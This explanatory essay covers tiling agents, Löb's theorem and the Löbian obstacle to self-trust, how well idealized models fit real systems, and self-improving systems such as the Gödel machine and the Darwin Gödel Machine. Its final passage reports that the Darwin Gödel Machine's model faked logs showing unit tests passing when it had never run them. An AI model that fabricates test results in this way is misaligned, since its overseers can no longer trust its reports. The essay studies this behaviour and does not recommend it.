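# Do proof-based tiling agents misdescribe real self-improving AI?

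## What is a proof-based tiling agent, and why can it not trust its own copy?

A tiling agent is a theoretical model of a machine that builds other machines or rewrites its own program. Its decision rule lets it approve successors that use the same rule and pursue the same goal, so the chain of successors can continue indefinitely. The name comes from geometry. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Tiling agents theory* compares agents whose successors closely resemble them to repeating tiles on a plane. Researchers study such agents because an AI system that can improve itself might lose the goal its designers gave it over a series of improvements. Each version has to judge the next, which may be more capable.

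In 2013 Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff gave the problem a mathematical form in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in California. Their agent is proof-based, meaning it takes an action only after proving from its axioms that the action achieves its goal. Building a successor counts as an action, so the agent must also prove that the successor will serve the goal. But a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 implies that such an agent can in general approve only successors that reason from a weaker theory than its own. This limit, known as the Löbian obstacle, prevents the agent from approving an exact copy of itself.

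The theorem is beyond dispute, but people disagree about its bearing on real machines. Large language models and other learned systems, whose behaviour comes mainly from parameters fitted to data, do not need proofs from fixed axioms before they act, and critics conclude that the obstacle exists only in the formal model. Defenders of the model grant that it simplifies but think it captures something general. MIRI's *New report* (2015) on Patrick LaVictoire's introduction to Löb's theorem gives their reason, which is that the theorem illustrates the kind of self-reference that arises whenever an algorithm treats its own output as part of the universe it reasons about. Judging between the two sides requires examining the model and the proof in some detail.

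### Two registers and two agents

The model takes its vocabulary from mathematical logic. A formal theory consists of a precise language, a list of axioms in that language, and rules for deriving new sentences from old ones. A proof is a finite list of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule, so a machine can check it line by line. Peano arithmetic, or PA, is the standard theory of the whole numbers from zero up. Its axioms cover counting, addition, multiplication and mathematical induction. A theory is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation, and sound if everything it proves is true. Soundness is the stronger property, because a consistent theory can prove a false sentence as long as it does not also prove its negation. Logicians can code programs and memory states as numbers, so a theory of arithmetic can describe a computer and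 the agents running on it.

For example, suppose a computer has two registers, memory cells that each hold a number, and the goal G is for the two numbers to have the sum 8 and the product 12. The symbol ∅ stands for the harmless default of leaving the registers alone. An agent called A0 writes a pair of numbers to the registers only if it has proved that doing so achieves G. If it considers 2 and 6, PA proves in a few lines that their sum is 8 and their product is 12, so A0 writes them. The numbers 3 and 5 have the right sum, but their product is 15. A sound theory contains no proof that this pair achieves G, so A0 does not write it.

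A second agent, A1, is deciding whether to build A0. A1 is also proof-based, and must prove that building A0 leads to either G or ∅ (∅ is included because A0 may find no proof and do nothing). Here □S means "the theory proves the sentence S", and b → G means "if A0 takes action b, then G comes about". A1's argument would run as follows.

1. A0's program operates the registers only on a valid proof. A1 can verify this from the program itself: for every action b, if A0 takes b, then □(b → G).
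2. Whatever A0's theory proves is true, so if □(b → G), then b → G.
3. Hence, for every action b, if A0 takes b, then G comes about.
4. If A0 takes no action, the registers stay as they were, which is ∅.
5. So building A0 leads to G or to ∅.

Steps 1 and 4 are facts about a program, and steps 3 and 5 are ordinary logic. The argument therefore depends on step 2, which goes from "A0 proved it" to "it is true". To take that step for every action A0 might consider, A1 needs a statement of the form □S → S for each sentence S that could come up. Together, these statements are the soundness schema of the theory. In work on tiling agents, saying that one agent "trusts" another means only that the first can prove the soundness schema for the theory that the second uses.

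If A0 and A1 use the same theory, A1 cannot take step 2. That step looks like the safest of the five, because A1 already acts on whatever its own theory proves, and A0 does no more than that.

### Löb's theorem

Kurt Gödel built a sentence equivalent to its own unprovability and showed that PA, if consistent, does not prove it. In 1952 the logician Leon Henkin asked whether PA proves a sentence equivalent to its own provability. Löb's answer three years later, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* recounts, followed from a more general result. PA proves "if PA proves S, then S" only when it already proves S, even though every sentence PA proves is true of the whole numbers.

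The proof needs a way for a theory of numbers to discuss its own proofs. Gödel's coding assigns a number to every sentence and to every proof, and □S then becomes an arithmetical statement: there exists a number that codes a proof of S. Löb isolated three conditions that this provability predicate satisfies. For a theory T that includes PA:

- **Necessitation.** If T proves S, then T proves □S. Given a finished proof, T can carry out the check that it is one.
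- **Distribution**, which logicians also call Axiom K. T proves □(R → S) → (□R → □S). Someone who has a proof of "if R then S" and a proof of R can join them and add one line to get a proof of S.
- **Axiom 4.** T proves □S → □□S. The checking that necessitation relies on is so mechanical that T can prove, in general, that it always succeeds.

By Gödel's diagonalization lemma, for any property of sentences that the language can express, there is a sentence B that T proves equivalent to "B has this property".

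Let A be any sentence, and suppose that T proves □A → A. We want to show that T proves A. T proves each line below.

1. B ↔ (□B → A). The diagonalization lemma supplies such a B, a sentence equivalent to "if B has a proof, then A".
2. □(B → (□B → A)). T has just proved the left-to-right half of line 1, and by necessitation T also proves that this half has a proof.
3. □B → □(□B → A). By distribution, a proof of B would extend to a proof of "if B has a proof, then A".
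4. □B → (□□B → □A). This is distribution again, applied to the right-hand side of line 3.
5. □B → □□B. This is Axiom 4 for the sentence B.
6. □B → □A. Line 5 supplies the extra premise that line 4 asked for, so a proof of B would yield a proof of A.
7. □B → A. Line 6 leads from □B to □A, and the assumption □A → A leads from there to A.
8. B. Line 7 is exactly the right-hand side of line 1, so T proves the left-hand side.
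9. □B. T has proved B, and necessitation applies.
10. A. Lines 7 and 9 give it at once.

The argument first uses the assumption about A at line 7. The earlier lines work for every sentence, true or false, and are harmless because they show only that a proof of B would yield a proof of A, which doesn't commit T to anything about A itself. Self-trust adds the step from "A is provable" to A.

If T proved the whole soundness schema, it would prove □A → A for every A, and by Löb's theorem it would then prove every A, including 0 = 1. The single instance where A is 0 = 1 is enough to cause this. That instance, "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", amounts to "T does not prove 0 = 1", which means that T is consistent. So a theory that proves its own consistency also proves 0 = 1, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem as a special case of Löb's theorem.

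Andrew Critch gives a mathematical example in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016). Suppose that the Riemann Hypothesis, an open conjecture, is false, and that nobody knows it. A mathematician would still assert that if PA proves the hypothesis, then the hypothesis is true. But if PA could prove that conditional, it would also prove the Riemann Hypothesis, which is false by assumption.

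The ten-line proof would still hold if □ meant something other than provability. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) applies the same three conditions to the standard logics of knowledge and belief used in philosophy, game theory and computer science, where □S means that an agent knows or believes S. The logic of knowledge called S5 contains □S → S for every S, because nobody can know a falsehood. If self-referential sentences are added to S5, it proves everything. The logic of belief called KD45 assumes only that the agent does not believe a contradiction, not that its beliefs are true. But that assumption is the 0 = 1 instance of □S → S, so KD45 also proves everything once self-referential sentences are added. The obstacle therefore applies outside arithmetic, but only to agents whose beliefs satisfy all three conditions, which are demanding for any reasoner.

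In the register task, PA refutes the sentence "3 and 5 have the sum 8 and the product 12". To rule out that A0 will write 3 and 5 on the strength of a proof, A1 must first prove that A0's theory does not prove this false sentence. That amounts to proving the theory consistent, because an inconsistent theory proves every sentence, while a consistent theory never proves a sentence it refutes. But A1 uses the same theory, so Gödel's theorem rules out such a proof. Nik Weaver, in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), points out that a machine seeking assurance that it will reason correctly after rewriting its own code cannot affirm the soundness of its reasoning even before the change.

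### A proof in hand, and whatever the successor may prove

Löb's theorem makes an exception for sentences that the theory already proves. PA proves that 2 and 6 meet the goal, so it also proves "if PA proves that 2 and 6 meet the goal, then they do", because a conditional holds whenever its second half does. If A0 had given A1 its finished proof, A1 could have checked it line by line and reached the conclusion itself. A1 would not have needed the soundness schema, and the proof's origin would not have mattered.

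One way out is to make A0 show A1 its proofs every time. Weaver considers forbidding the second agent, A0, to act and using it only as a theorem-proving assistant to the first, A1. A1 then needs a far more limited kind of trust, which Weaver's system can supply. But the successor can no longer act on its own, so A1 has to stay in place and check each proof before acting, however many there are and however long they run.

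A1 could also predict what A0 will do. In the register task, A1 might work out that A0 will find the pair 2 and 6. After verifying that this pair meets the goal, A1 could build A0 without any general view about A0's theory. This is easy for two small numbers, but it fails in the case that motivates the subject, a successor more intelligent than its maker. MIRI's *New report* (2015), on Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares's paper *Vingean Reflection*, explains that an agent that could predict a smarter successor's actions in detail would already be as smart as the successor. An agent must therefore be able to trust a smarter successor without predicting its particular actions, a requirement called the Vingean principle.

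People reason this way about machines. Arbital's *Vingean reflection*, an entry on a website about mathematics and AI alignment, uses IBM's chess computer Deep Blue as its example. A programmer who could foresee each of its moves would have had to play chess as well as it did. Deep Blue's programmers instead had an abstract belief that its moves would tend towards winning, and this belief was well supported by how the program searched through possible continuations. The formal equivalent is a statement about all of A0's actions at once, "for every action b". A1 may establish that A0's registers change only on a valid proof, but it may not rely on a list of the changes. Arbital's rule is that a successor's actions should be mentioned only inside quantifiers, which are logical terms meaning "for every" and "there is".

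The two requirements conflict here. Löb's theorem is harmless for statements about particular actions, because A1 has the actual proof. The Vingean principle rules out those statements and leaves A1 with a claim about proofs that nobody has yet found, which is the kind of claim the theorem blocks. Fallenstein and Soares concede that real agents are unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on formal proofs. They chose proof because they considered it the best available formal model of abstract reasoning about a successor, and they held that the usual model of a rational agent as an expected utility maximizer does not reflect the Vingean principle at all.

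### A chain of successors that runs out

A theory can prove the soundness of a weaker theory but not its own. PA+1 is PA with the soundness schema for PA added as new axioms, so it proves that whatever PA proves is true. The schema here must also cover formulas with a free variable for a number, so that a single axiom handles every number, or every coded action, at once. PA+1 has no axiom about its own soundness. PA+2 is PA+1 together with the soundness schema for PA+1, and PA+3 adds one more layer in the same way.

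Suppose an agent A3 uses PA+3 and is considering whether to build A2, which uses PA+2. A2 acts only on a proof in PA+2 that the action leads to G or to ∅. The top layer of A3's theory states that such proofs can be relied on, so A3 has step 2 of the argument as an axiom. The other steps follow, and A3 builds A2. By the same argument one layer down, A2 approves A1, which uses PA+1, and A1 approves A0, which uses plain PA. A0 can still prove that 2 and 6 meet the goal and write them into the registers. But it cannot approve another agent that uses PA, because its theory has no added layer stating that proofs in PA can be relied on. Agents after A0 could be approved only if they gave up axioms of arithmetic itself.

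Starting with more layers only postpones the end. An agent with a hundred layers has a hundred generations ahead of it. An agent whose theory contains every finite layer can approve a successor with any finite number of layers, even a billion, but it has to choose a specific number, and each generation after that has fewer. Layers can also continue past the finite ones, numbered by what logicians call ordinals, which extend counting past infinity. The line of successors still ends, because every strictly descending sequence of ordinals is finite.

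Successive generations also lose mathematical ability. In the hydra game, a player cuts heads off a branching tree, and the tree grows new heads by a fixed rule after each cut. The player always wins eventually, whatever the strategy. PA can prove this for trees of any given height, but not for all heights at once. PA+1 can prove it for all heights, because it proves that PA has a proof for each height, and its extra layer lets it conclude that the statement is true for each height. An agent that uses PA+1 and builds a successor on PA has therefore built one that can prove less than it can, which is an odd outcome for a model of self-improvement.

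Bill Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) describes the general case as a sequence of agents, each of which proves that creating the next one achieves the goal, and whose theories prove a strictly smaller set of statements at every step. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted agents that avoid this decline. Their tiling principle requires that an agent be able to approve successors similar to itself, with the same decision rule and goal, and that this approval continue through the generations without weakening. The entry *Tiling Agents* on LessWrong, the online forum where much of this discussion took place, describes the problem as how the first agent can trust later agents to keep objectives similar to its own. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's 2013 paper does contain technical constructions that tile without losing strength, but the resulting agents hold some strange beliefs.

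The blocked copy of A0 may be safe. PA is sound, so a second agent that acted only on PA's proofs would also write only pairs that meet the goal, and a human mathematician could see this. But A0's own rule does not allow it to build the copy, so an agent in its position must forgo good successors unless it acts on something other than proof.

### Self-modification as an ordinary action

The last of the three requirements, the naturalistic principle, is that an agent must judge building or rewriting an agent by the same rule as any other action. An agent is part of the world it acts on, so attaching a new processor to it is a physical event, like moving a box. A separate rule for changes to the agent would have to specify whether the processor counts as part of the agent. The agent could also easily evade separate rules. If its rules forbid a certain change to its own code but are laxer about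 external devices, it can build an external device that makes the change.

Without this principle, the obstacle would be easy to avoid. One could give the agent separate standards for external and internal actions. An external action must provably achieve G. An internal action, which changes the agent itself, must leave behind an agent that takes only actions that provably meet these same two standards. A successor of equal strength then passes, because the parent doesn't have to conclude that the successor's proofs are true. It only has to show that the successor will require proofs of the right kind, which step 1 of A1's argument already shows.

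Without the distinction between internal and external, the natural single standard is that an action is acceptable if it achieves the goal or if the theory proves that it is acceptable. If ψ is the statement "writing 3 and 5 is acceptable", then □ψ → ψ holds by definition, because a proof of acceptability is one of the two ways to be acceptable. By Löb's theorem, the theory then proves ψ. The same argument works for any other action, however bad, so an agent with this standard would approve everything. This is a practical case of Henkin's question about sentences equivalent to their own provability: such sentences are provable, and the agent's safety rule contains one.

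Weaver suggests a milder restriction, which is to limit the parts of its own source code that a self-modifying agent may rewrite. This protects the trusted core from changes and makes the agent's own proofs manageable. It also separates the agent from the rest of the world at the edge of the protected code, but the agent can still build things outside that edge.

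## Which features of the model are idealized, and which of them produce the obstacle?

An idealization is an assumption that a modeller knows is false of the real thing but makes anyway to simplify the analysis. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's model contains at least six. Its agents act only on proof. They all reason from the same fixed axiom system. Their goal is a sentence that is either true or false. They know their world completely, and it is deterministic, meaning each state determines the next. They have unlimited computing time and memory. A parent can tell from its successor's code what the successor will and won't do.

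None of the six assumptions is true of a learned system, but they do not contribute equally to the obstacle. A1's argument for building A0 relied on the premise that A0's program acts only on proof, and it failed at the step from "A0 proved it" to "it is true". An assumption produces the obstacle only if, without it, that step would hold or become unnecessary.

### What each assumption does in the derivation

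Both agents act only on proof. A1 uses this fact about A0 as a premise when reasoning about what A0 will do. Because A1 follows the same rule, it refuses to build A0 when it cannot prove the soundness schema. Suppose A1 could act on strong evidence instead. It might observe that mathematicians have used PA since the nineteenth century without meeting a contradiction, conclude that PA is very probably sound, and build A0. Löb's theorem would still hold, and A1 still could not prove the soundness schema, but it would no longer need to. The derivation therefore depends on the rule of acting only on proof, though not on proof in the strict sense, since beliefs that satisfy Löb's three conditions can lead to the same obstacle.

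The model assumes one fixed axiom system, which means that parent and successor share a theory and that neither ever extends it. The derivation of the obstacle needs the shared theory, since a parent using PA+1 can approve a successor using PA. The ban on extensions matters less, because if agents add axioms by a mechanical rule, everything they could ever add forms one larger theory, and the same difficulty applies to that theory.

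The goal has to be a sentence because only sentences have proofs, but it need not be all-or-nothing. A1's argument still fails at the same place if we replace "the sum is 8 and the product is 12" with "the expected score of this action is at least 90 out of 100". The derivation needs a standard for acceptable actions that the theory can state and can prove an action meets. Replacing the goal sentence with a disposition that training has left in a network's parameters, and that nobody has written down, would be a much larger departure from the model.

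A0 can find proofs to act on because it has complete knowledge of a deterministic world. No theory can prove whether a bridge will survive next winter the way PA can prove what 2 and 6 add up to, so in an uncertain world A0 would find fewer proofs and would more often do nothing. A1's difficulty would remain, because it concerns whether A0's proofs can be relied on, not how many there are. The 2013 paper also extends the formalism to deterministic worlds that the agent knows only in part. The assumption fits self-modification better than it seems to. Yudkowsky's 2013 post announcing the paper, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, concedes that first-order logic, the language of the model, fits most environments poorly. He makes an exception for the inside of a computer chip, where engineers use energy to keep every state sharply distinct, and he expects self-modification to take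 place there at first.

It is harder to say whether the assumption of unlimited computation produces the obstacle. In the derivation, □S means that a proof of S exists, whatever its length, but a real A0 would stop searching at some point. If A1 knows that A0 will never look at proofs longer than a million symbols, it can in principle avoid the obstacle, because there are finitely many such candidates and PA can prove, by checking each one, that none proves 0 = 1. Strictly, then, the derivation does need the assumption. But this check covers every proof that A0 could ever find, so A1 would gain nothing by delegating the work. The assumption is harmless only if no other check would do the job with much less computation.

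The model assumes that A1 can read A0's code, which lets A1 establish that A0's registers change only on a valid proof. A programmer can find such a rule in the source of a proof checker, but nobody can read one off billions of fitted parameters. Dropping this assumption does not help A1, because it would then lack this premise as well as the step from provability to truth, and would refuse to build A0 before the question of soundness came up.

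A completely known world and readable code make the agent's task easier than any real machine's, so a critic cannot explain the obstacle away by pointing out that real machines lack these advantages. The requirement to act only on proof makes the task harder, because real machines act on much less. Criticism of the model is most likely to succeed if it targets this requirement.

### Three principles that conflict

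Yudkowsky and Herreshoff trace the obstacle to requiring that an agent satisfy the Vingean, tiling and naturalistic principles all at once, rather than to simplifications of the world.

A1 can build a successor if it gives up any one of the three principles. Without the Vingean principle, it can predict A0's actions and check them itself; without the tiling principle, it can give A0 a weaker theory; and without the naturalistic principle, it can approve an exact copy under a separate rule for changes to itself. When all three apply, A1 needs a general claim about A0's proofs, A0's theory must be as strong as A1's, and the claim must conclude that the goal is achieved, just as it would if A1 were moving a box. So an agent that acts only on proof effectively needs the soundness schema for its own theory.

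These principles differ from ordinary idealizations. Mäki (2019), in *Puzzled by idealizations and understanding their functions*, notes that some ideal assumptions express norms, which are states of affairs that people recommend and pursue. The tiling principle is of this kind. Showing that current machines do not satisfy it is therefore no objection, since the aim was to find out how a machine could. A critic would have to argue that a self-improving system can keep its goal without satisfying the principle. The diagnosis also assumes that the agent acts on proof. Löb's theorem gives no reason to think that an agent acting on good evidence could not satisfy all three principles together.

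### A looser rule for internal changes

Of the three escapes, the separate rule for internal changes looks the most practical. A1 must still prove that its external actions achieve the goal. But to approve a copy of itself, it only has to confirm from the code that the copy follows the same two standards, which does not require the soundness schema. The copy can approve another copy in the same way, so the chain can continue indefinitely.

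Yudkowsky and Herreshoff reject the looser rule because agents can also be built outside the machine. Suppose a second computer, wired to the same two registers, stands next to A1's. The rule lets A1 install the copy in its own memory, because that is an internal change. Loading the same program onto the second computer is an external action, so A1 must prove that doing so leads to the goal or to the harmless default. That proof requires the soundness schema, and the obstacle returns in full. The rule treats the two copies differently because of where they run, even though they would write the same numbers and their location makes no difference to the goal.

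New hardware raises the same problem in reverse. Suppose A1 can attach a processor that would run part of its reasoning. If attaching it counts as external, A1 has to prove that the processor's conclusions will be true, and it cannot. The designers must therefore class the processor as internal, and they need a definition that justifies this. A cable might qualify a device as part of the agent, but the designers would also have to decide about a radio link or a rented server on another continent, and do so before several rounds of redesign have changed what the machine looks like. A generous definition, under which anything that runs the agent's decision rule is part of the agent, would also include the second computer. The looser internal standard would then govern some of the agent's most consequential acts, and it considers only the program that results from a change. It would not penalize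 a new processor for drawing so much power that the registers failed.

How much this matters depends on the machine. For a program confined to one computer, with fixed hardware and no means of starting other programs, the boundary is easy to draw and the split rule may be good enough. This is in some tension with Yudkowsky's reason for assuming a deterministic world, because the split rule works best for an agent that modifies itself only inside a chip. The case against the rule gets stronger as the agent becomes able to build things and acquire computing power elsewhere.

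### What the authors did not claim

Critics of the 2013 paper sometimes overlook its disclaimers. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff denied that the difficulty will block the development of AI. Löb's theorem stops an agent with this particular decision rule, and a programmer can give a self-improving machine a different one. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also denied that their formalism suits an actual AI. In his post, Yudkowsky called the paper's content "very far off from how a realistic AI would work" and explained that they used first-order logic because it has well-developed tools for self-reference.

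The remaining disclaimer in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, that a real agent would not be the same construction with probabilities added, matters most for comparisons with learned systems. The abstract calls the paper's own extension to probabilistic worlds and expected utility "very crude" and leaves open how a self-modifying probabilistic agent should decide at all. One reason is that new information can overturn a probabilistic conclusion but never a proof. Limited computation is a separate problem, for which the paper considers three decision rules and finds none adequate. The first is to take the best possible action, which a limited agent cannot search for. The second is to accept any action that is good enough, which is too weak a requirement. The third is Jürgen Schmidhuber's criterion, under which a program switches to a new version once it has proved the switch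 worthwhile, and it leaves too much unspecified.

Yudkowsky argued, by analogy to chess, that if someone cannot solve even these simple problems, they must be very far from building a stable self-modifying AI. He added that nobody can be certain the analogy holds. He proposed something like mathematical reasoning only for certain types of self-modification, during some stages of development, where an error could be catastrophic and a small chance of error at every step would add up.

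A critic in the discussion under the post asked why anyone should model a self-improving AI as a theorem prover at all, rather than as, say, the Chinese economy or a chess program that adjusts how it weighs positions based on which weightings win more games. He thought that with so many unrelated models available, work on any one of them was very unlikely to be relevant. Yudkowsky answered that research has to start from some formal model, and that listing five key properties the tiling design lacks would itself be significant progress.

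The chess program is the more useful of the two comparisons. It modifies itself and relies on statistics, and Löb's theorem never comes into it. But it also never has to judge whether its later versions will keep the goal, because its programmers defined winning where its adjustments cannot change it. Another participant in the same discussion thought the model differs from contemporary AI less in self-modification than in having an agent that reasons about how its own beliefs and decisions will change, and whether the change is for the better. That the agent reasons this way is a seventh assumption, and the derivation needs it, because an agent that never reasons about its successor's reasoning has no use for a soundness schema.

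### When a false assumption matters

Scientists often use false assumptions, so a false assumption alone is not enough to discredit a model. Michael Weisberg's *Three Kinds of Idealization* (2007) describes idealization as intentionally introducing distortion into theories, and finds that philosophers agree little about what justifies it. Mäki separates idealizations from errors, lies and hypotheses. Scientists drop a hypothesis when they find that it is false, but they know from the start that an idealization is false.

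Mäki's example is an economic model of a country with no foreign trade. An economist who uses it may be claiming that trade is too small to matter for the purpose, that the model applies only to countries with little trade, that leaving trade out makes the mathematics manageable, or that a later version will include it. Each of these claims can be true or false, and none of them requires that such a country exist. Yudkowsky defends the assumption of a fully known world mostly in the last way, as a first step to improve on later. He defends the assumption of proof by saying that the model applies to certain dangerous self-modifications. A critic of the proof assumption therefore has to show that the model fails for those self-modifications, not merely that chatbots don't prove theorems.

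The best-known account of how to check an idealization is by the philosopher Ernan McMullin, who wrote in 1985 about a practice he traced to Galileo. His procedure is to put the missing complications back and see what happens to the result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* distinguishes Galilean idealizations, which deliberately distort, as a frictionless plane does, from Aristotelian ones, which strip away properties that seem irrelevant. Luo and Chua (2026), in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization*, illustrate McMullin's procedure with Niels Bohr's 1913 model of the hydrogen atom, which ignored relativity even though electrons in low orbits move at an appreciable fraction of the speed of light. Arnold Sommerfeld later added relativity. His theory refined Bohr's energy levels, predicted the observed fine structure of hydrogen's spectrum, and reduced to Bohr's model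 for slow electrons, so Bohr's main results had not depended on the omission. Luo and Chua connect this procedure with the philosopher John Earman's rule that an effect is not genuine if it disappears when the idealizations are removed.

Under this rule, a false assumption in the tiling-agents model matters if relaxing it removes the obstacle. Several philosophers object to tests of this kind. Weisberg read McMullin as demanding a return to a complete representation of the target, which no science has. Knuuttila and Morgan's *Deidealization* (2019) argues that modellers cannot simply reverse their simplifications, because models are not flexible enough and removing an idealization takes creative work. Luo and Chua accept both points but keep a modest version of the test, in which modellers compare the model with a less idealized one, a piece at a time, to learn the range within which its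 conclusions hold. Sommerfeld's correction, for example, was informative even though he still treated the proton as having no internal structure.

The modest version is the right one for tiling agents, since nobody has a complete theory of learned systems to return to. However, some distortions cannot be removed without dismantling the model, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports from work by Robert Batterman and Collin Rice. Acting only on proof may be one of them. Without it, "trust" in the sense of proving a soundness schema has no role, so the obstacle disappears trivially. It is more informative to replace proof with another standard, such as a threshold of confidence or a record of passed tests, and ask whether an agent that judges by that standard can endorse a successor that also judges by it.

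Gradual relaxation can mislead in a different way. The encyclopedia describes Ronald Laymon's proposal that an idealized result carries over to real systems if their behaviour approaches the ideal behaviour as their properties approach the ideal ones. This condition sometimes fails, and the ideal system then behaves unlike every system near it. In a series of agents that act at 99% confidence, at 99.9%, and so on towards certainty, the obstacle might grow steadily or appear only at certainty. In the second case, the theorem could be a poor guide even to an agent that is almost certain of everything it acts on.

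When an idealization is removed, the result can also persist for a different reason. An agent that cannot read its successor's code will still refuse to build it, but not because of Löb's theorem. The difficulty supports the model only if it persists because the agent is relying on a successor whose standard of reasoning is as strong as its own.

Finally, the test depends on what the model is for. *Idealization* (Elliott-Graves and Weisberg 2014) distinguishes three types of idealization, each with its own justification. Galilean idealization is a temporary convenience. Minimalist idealization keeps only the factors that make the essential difference, and its distortions may be permanent. In multiple-models idealization, scientists use several incompatible models for different purposes. Yudkowsky presented the tiling model as a starting point, which is close to the Galilean type. Those who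 say that Löb's theorem illustrates a general problem of self-reference are treating the model as minimalist, and they need evidence that the same self-reference creates the same obstacle in systems that don't prove anything.

| Assumption | Does the derivation need it? | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Action only on proof | Yes, or another standard that satisfies Löb's conditions | Can an agent that acts on evidence endorse a successor that judges evidence as it does? |
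| One fixed axiom system | It needs a shared theory, but not a ban on extensions by rule | Does the difficulty persist when agents revise their principles from experience? |
| A goal that is met or not met | It needs only a standard that the theory can state and prove | Does the difficulty persist for a utility function, or for a goal that nobody has written down? |
| A fully known, deterministic world | No | Does uncertainty about the world remove the difficulty, or only make proofs scarcer? |
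| No limit on computation | Strictly, yes | Can a limited agent vouch for a successor's limited reasoning more cheaply than by redoing it? |
| Code that a parent can check by inspection | No, it makes approval easier | When a parent has to rely on testing, does it still face a question about its own standard of judgement? |
| An agent that reasons about its successor's reasoning | Yes | Do real systems judge their successors in this way, or does something outside them decide? |

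## How do existing self-improving systems decide which changes to keep?

One decision rule that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff considered comes from an older design, the Gödel machine. Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003) describes a program that rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite is beneficial. Engineers have since built programs that rewrite themselves, but these keep or discard changes based on test results. AI laboratories build each new model with growing help from the previous one, and people decide what to train and release.

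### A machine that rewrites itself only on proof

A Gödel machine starts with an ordinary problem solver, which acts in the world and collects rewards, and a proof searcher. The proof searcher works from axioms describing the hardware, the environment, the rewards, the resources that computation uses, and the machine's own initial code. It looks for a replacement program and a proof that switching to it now leads to more expected reward over the rest of the machine's life than keeping the current code. When it finds both, the machine switches to the replacement, which may change anything, including the proof searcher.

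Keeping the present code also means continuing the search, so the proof must account for better rewrites the searcher might still find. Suppose a rewrite would double the speed of the problem solver but delete the searcher. The machine may adopt it only if it can prove that the extra speed is worth more than the later improvements it would give up. This is why Schmidhuber calls the machine's rewrites globally optimal, relative to its axioms and initial search method.

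It is less clear how Löb's theorem applies to the Gödel machine than to A1. The machine has to prove only that switching to a new program is better than keeping the current one, not that the new program will succeed. But whether or not it switches, it may later rewrite itself again, based on proofs that nobody has found yet. To rule out a harmful rewrite, it would again need to infer that a statement is true because it has been proved. Schmidhuber notes that even with unlimited computing power, the machine must ignore improvements whose benefit cannot be proved from its axioms, and that a real machine must also ignore those whose proofs it cannot find in the time and memory it has. He was not worried by this, because without a proof "humans cannot do much either".

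Nobody has built a full Gödel machine. The proof searcher is efficient only up to a constant factor, which may be enormous. More basically, the changes engineers care about do not seem to have proofs of benefit. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding a tool for running tests to a coding agent, a language model that writes and runs software. The tool's effect depends on the model's training and on the task, and a tool that suits one set-up may confuse the agent in another. Nobody has axioms from which to derive how a trained network will react to a new tool, so a Gödel machine built around such a network would probably go on searching for a proof and keep its original code.

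### Keeping whatever still works

Zhang and colleagues replaced proof with experiment in the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), a system that evolves coding agents. Each agent consists of a language model and Python code that gives the model its tools and instructions. The agents can rewrite this code but cannot change the model's parameters. The first agent is deliberately simple, with one tool for running commands and another for viewing and overwriting files.

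The DGM stores working agents in an archive and draws parents from it at random. The odds depend on an agent's score α on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with automatic checks, and on the number n of its working children:

weight = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

The first factor favours high scorers, and the second favours agents with few children. An agent that solves half the tasks and has no children gets a weight of 0.5, about ten times the weight of a childless agent that solves a fifth of them. Once the better agent has nine working children, their weights are almost equal. Every agent in the archive remains eligible for selection unless it solves every task.

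The DGM produces a child by first having a separate model, OpenAI's o1, read the parent's code and the log of a task that the parent failed. o1 proposes one general improvement and writes it up as a software issue. The parent handles the issue like any other programming task, but edits a copy of its own code, which becomes the child. The DGM tests the child on ten tasks and discards it if it does not run or can no longer edit code. Otherwise the child joins the archive and attempts more tasks, which give a better estimate of its score.

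A child can therefore survive without being better than its parent. Its score affects only how often it becomes a parent itself. In the best agent's line of descent, two changes produced a child that scored below its parent on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source projects. The Gödel machine would have rejected both changes unless it could prove that they would lead to improvements later.

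The DGM can use such a loose standard because a bad child does little harm. Only 51.3% of the children in the SWE-bench run could still edit code, but all of them ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment with a time limit, and the system discarded the broken ones. A1 has no sandbox, so once it has built A0, A0 writes to the registers.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the SWE-bench tasks, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. On Polyglot, a benchmark of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The changes included an editing tool that could replace a single passage of a file and a routine that made several attempts at a task and picked the best. Zhang and colleagues also ran three variants to find out which parts of the system mattered. The Polyglot figures below come from a sample of 50 tasks, so the full system scores 38.0% there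 rather than 30.7%.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot sample |
|---|---|---|
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The first agent does all the editing | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| The highest scorer is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive, only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The second row is the most relevant to self-improvement. In that variant, the agents got better at programming but the editor never changed, and the best score still rose by 19 points, compared with 30 for the full system. Most of the gain on SWE-bench therefore came from search over designs, and a smaller share came from agents getting better at redesigning themselves. This split is uncertain. One DGM run on SWE-bench took two weeks and cost about $22,000, and the three repeat runs that Zhang and colleagues report were all on Polyglot.

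The improvements partly carried over to other models. When Zhang and colleagues ran the best SWE-bench agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 59.5% of a 200-task sample, compared with 19.0% with the original code. The agent evolved on Polyglot helped other models much less, raising Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 35.6% to 36.8%.

### A perfect score from a disabled detector

The DGM's language model sometimes faked its tool use, writing a log that showed all the unit tests passing when it had never run them. Sakana AI, which co-developed the system, adds in *The Darwin Gödel Machine* that the fake log then became part of the agent's context, so the agent later treated its changes as tested.

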